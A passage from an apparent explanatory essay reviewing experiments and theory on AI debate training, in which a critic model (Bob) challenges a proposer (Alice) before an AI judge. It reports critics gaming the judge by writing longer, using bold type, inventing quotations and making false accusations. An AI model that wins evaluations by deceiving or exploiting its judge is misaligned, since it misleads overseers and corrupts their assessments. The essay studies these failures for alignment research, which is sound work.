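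Bob could have been a better critic. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the team rewarded correct classifications, but improved only slowly when the reward was for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

### Whether a word limit is a rule of the game

In all of these debate results, Bob's critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, they grew much longer, and Bob won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The team's shorter article, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that accuracy then collapsed. Alice can learn only from the difference between what right and wrong answers earn her, and that difference almost disappears when the judge rejects nearly everything.

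This is the most direct evidence so far of what debaters learn when they may say anything that helps them win. Although the reward was zero-sum and there was an opponent with a strong incentive to expose mistakes, Bob learned that writing more earned more reward than finding mistakes.

A word limit can be seen as an ordinary debate rule. The 2018 proposal already had debaters make short statements, and every debate has to end. A critic with 150 words can still lie, distract or withhold information, so only the protocol limits its strategy. On this view, the team tried one protocol, found that it failed, and replaced it with a better one.

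But the word limit blocks only one way of exploiting one judge, whereas the rule that Alice's subtotals must add up defeats any liar, however clever, as long as the judge can add and Bob can find the false half. With 150 words, Bob turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game. A cleverer critic might find a false objection that persuades the judge in 50 words. The need for the limit shows that an opponent and a zero-sum reward were not enough with this judge.

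A developer also has to notice that a limit is needed. A critic who wins almost every debate is easy to spot, but if the critic talked the judge out of only one correct answer in ten, people without an answer key might not notice. A strict limit can also put a truthful debater at a disadvantage, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

The team accepts that Bob may lie, and compares him to a highly motivated defence lawyer. It explains that the developer keeps only Alice's first answer at deployment, so on this view Bob's bluffs do no harm as long as Alice's answers improve. However, Alice and Bob are the same model, so training that teaches Bob to bluff also changes the model that people will use. The team mentions that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, but its accuracy figures can't show whether Bob's dishonesty carries over.

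The contrast between true answers and honest statements was starker with a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had fewer than 50 words for its verdict. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy nearly to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But much of the rebuttal consisted of capital letters and accusations against Bob.

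### Why other experiments went differently

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment with worse results. The experiment used a similar game, with the open model Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic and a weaker model as judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable during training.

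Accuracy can rise while this happens. A judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones performs very poorly, but the proposer still earns three times as much reward on average for a correct solution. Training goes wrong when the two acceptance rates converge, as they did for Alice when Bob had no length limit.

The Google DeepMind team suspects that the Qwen problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them and recognise correct solutions, so the experimenters had to shorten its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic that is already good at finding errors may have little left to learn except persuasion. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in their models, judges, limits and training methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

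Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debaters, but the debaters learned almost nothing. They used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long stories, and a stronger model checked the final sub-claims. In a sample debate after training, Bob's probabilities were all close to 50%, and Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Her rewards stayed negative or near zero. In the runs with the smallest model, a measure of how far her behaviour had moved from its starting point was almost flat.

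Bob's vagueness is understandable because Guan and Hou trained him to minimise the squared difference between his probability and the truth. If he says 50%, he always loses 0.25. If he says 90%, he loses 0.01 when the claim is true and 0.81 when it is false. When he can't tell true claims from false ones and half of them are true, saying 50% gives him the lowest average loss.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the failure is structural, a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. They acknowledge that their models were small, their debates shallow and their rewards noisy, and the largest model needed four days for 120 rounds of training. They also replaced Bob's zero-sum reward with a score for accuracy, so they did not train him on the game in the theorem. Alice barely changed during training, so training did not lead her to a bad equilibrium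 or any other.

| Experiment | Debaters | Task | What training did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Hidden stories, assigned answers | Judge four points more accurate |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, critic limited to 150 words or fewer | Hard mathematics | Answers improved and judge stayed reliable for longer |
| Concurrent experiment | Qwen3-30B, short reasoning | Easier mathematics | Answers improved and judge became less reliable |
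| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Long stories, split into sub-claims | Almost nothing |

Training seems to lead debaters to the truthful strategy only if they are capable and the task leaves them something to learn. Elasky and colleagues found that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The Gemini critic had the potential to do this, whereas Guan and Hou's estimator seems to have had little initial ability for training to improve.

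It is less clear whether the critic has to learn too. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and the team calls it essential to train the debater and critic together. But the team also cites an experiment that simulated training by selecting the most successful of many drafts, where optimising the critic added little. If a fixed critic is enough, there is much less reason to make debaters compete in training.

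### Convergence to whatever the judge rewards

More optimistic theoretical work examines whether repeated play leads to equilibrium. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study two players who repeatedly choose from an enormous set of possible statements. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the single best statement every time. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, their average behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

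Debaters can't try every possible statement, since a 1,000-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Chen and colleagues assume that each player has an oracle, a black box that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Even an exact oracle doesn't guarantee low regret in general. But if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, average regret after T rounds is at most about √(ln N / T), where N is the number of possible statements. For 1,000-bit messages, ln N is about 693, so average regret is at most about 0.01 after seven million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

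This result is encouraging, but it concerns average behaviour over all the rounds, while a developer deploys the final model. It also assumes an oracle that finds the best reply to an opponent, which is most of what training has to achieve. Chen and colleagues did not train any models in their experiment. They had GPT-3.5 models debate 100 easy questions, and the judge chose the right answer somewhat more often when they added noise in two ways at once, though the improvement was only just statistically significant.

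Even with a perfect oracle, the debaters converge to an equilibrium of the game that the judge's verdicts define. If the judge always reads line 300 as 90, the debaters learn to defend a total of 50,050. Lechner and colleagues point out that this kind of work assumes the equilibrium answer is correct. It also fixes the payoffs in advance, so the debaters never have to learn what the judge will accept.

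### Debaters who must learn what the judge accepts

In the model that Lechner and colleagues published in November 2026, the debaters have to work out which strategy wins. Questions arrive one at a time. Alice answers yes or no, the two sides exchange arguments, and the judge rules. The judge uses one rule from a set that the debaters know, but they don't know which one. Under any rule in the set, the side with the true answer has a winning strategy. The debaters see each verdict but never the true answer. Success is measured by how often Alice answers wrongly.

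A small example shows that the debaters' exact aims matter. Alice and Bob debate the same question every round. Alice has two arguments, one sound and one hollow, but doesn't know which is which. If she uses the sound one, the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the hollow one, the judge gives whichever answer Bob supports. She picks a random combination of answer and argument, keeps using it while it wins, and drops it permanently once it loses.

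Suppose Bob wants to minimise the number of rounds he could lose in the worst case. In that case, Alice uses the sound argument with the true answer every time, and he loses every round whatever he does. By this standard all his strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with her. There is a one in four chance that Alice starts with the false answer and the hollow argument. If Bob always agrees, she then wins every round and never changes, so 1,000 rounds give at least 250 wrong answers on average.

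If Bob instead minimises regret, which here counts only the losses he could have avoided, he has to oppose Alice every time. She then loses whenever she tries anything other than the true answer with the sound argument, and she finds that combination after 1.5 losses on average. Lechner and colleagues prove more generally that the number of wrong answers Alice gives can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. This is because one debater loses each round, and when Alice's answer is wrong, whichever debater loses could have won.

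Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to the second version, because it rewards Bob on average for the debates he can win. So the example is more a reason to avoid a badly chosen objective than a reason to avoid current training methods.

Minimising regret can still fail. In one example, the answer to one question is unknown, and the judge announces it regardless of what the debaters say. The answer to every other question is "no", but Alice must choose between two arguments, only one of which survives Bob's objection. Nothing she has seen before helps her choose. If she faces only new questions of this kind, she loses about half the time however well she plays, so her worst-case regret over T rounds is T/2.

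By that standard, Alice is also optimal if she guesses at random every time the special question comes up, because her regret is still T/2. If the question comes up in every round, she keeps being wrong half the time, whereas debaters who cooperate to learn the truth are wrong at most once, because they learn the answer from the first verdict.

Lechner and colleagues present this as a case where opponents fail and cooperating debaters succeed, and suggest that developers should look more closely at cooperation. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because a competitive Alice who remembered the first verdict would have the same worst-case regret and would also be wrong at most once. The failure comes from using worst-case regret as the standard, since it doesn't distinguish this Alice from the one in the example. Cooperation also assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, but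 debate is supposed to work even when a developer can't count on that.

### What misjudged rounds cost

Lechner and colleagues find exactly how hard a set of possible rules is for cooperating debaters to learn. They draw a tree of every way the debates could go and use it to calculate d, the largest number of wrong answers that a series of questions and verdicts can force on the best deterministic learner. The debaters can learn with a limited number of mistakes if and only if d is finite.

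This assumes a judge who always applies the rule correctly. If the judge can give the wrong verdict in up to k rounds, then for some sets of rules every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomised strategy keeps the expected number below 16kd for any set of rules, so no set is worse than these by more than a constant factor.

The proof uses a search for a single good argument. Exactly one of 4d arguments persuades the judge if the answer to the question is "yes", and none does if the answer is "no". With d equal to 10, there are 40 arguments, and the debaters can test two in each round, so they need 20 rounds to test them all. If Alice alternates between "yes" and "no" during those rounds, she gives ten wrong answers and then knows the truth.

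But if the judge may wrongly reject the good argument five times, one rejection doesn't show that an argument is bad. The debaters have to test every argument six times, which takes 120 rounds and gives 60 wrong answers, 50 more than if the judge made no errors.

Errors in feedback do much less harm to a learner that is shown the answers than to one that learns only whether it won or lost. If k of the answers shown are wrong, the learner makes about k extra mistakes, plus some that matter less as k grows. A debater who loses a round can't tell whether the answer was false, the argument was bad, or the judge made a mistake. So even if the judge errs in only 1% of rounds, the debaters may be wrong many times more often than that, however long they train.

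These are worst cases. Real models start out knowing a lot about what persuades a judge, and nobody has estimated d for a real one.

Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Another of Lechner and colleagues' examples shows why this distinction matters. Every question has the same unknown answer, and debaters who argue at random get the right verdict three times in four. By going with the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. But if the judge misjudges a random third of the rounds, always in favour of the wrong answer, the right verdict comes up with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and the verdicts give no information about the answer.

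In the theorem, the misjudged rounds occur at random, but the errors are all in the same direction. A trained critic is also likely to cause errors in one direction, because it is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution. The theorem has a fixed limit on the number of misjudged rounds, but a critic that learns to exploit the judge causes more of them as training continues.
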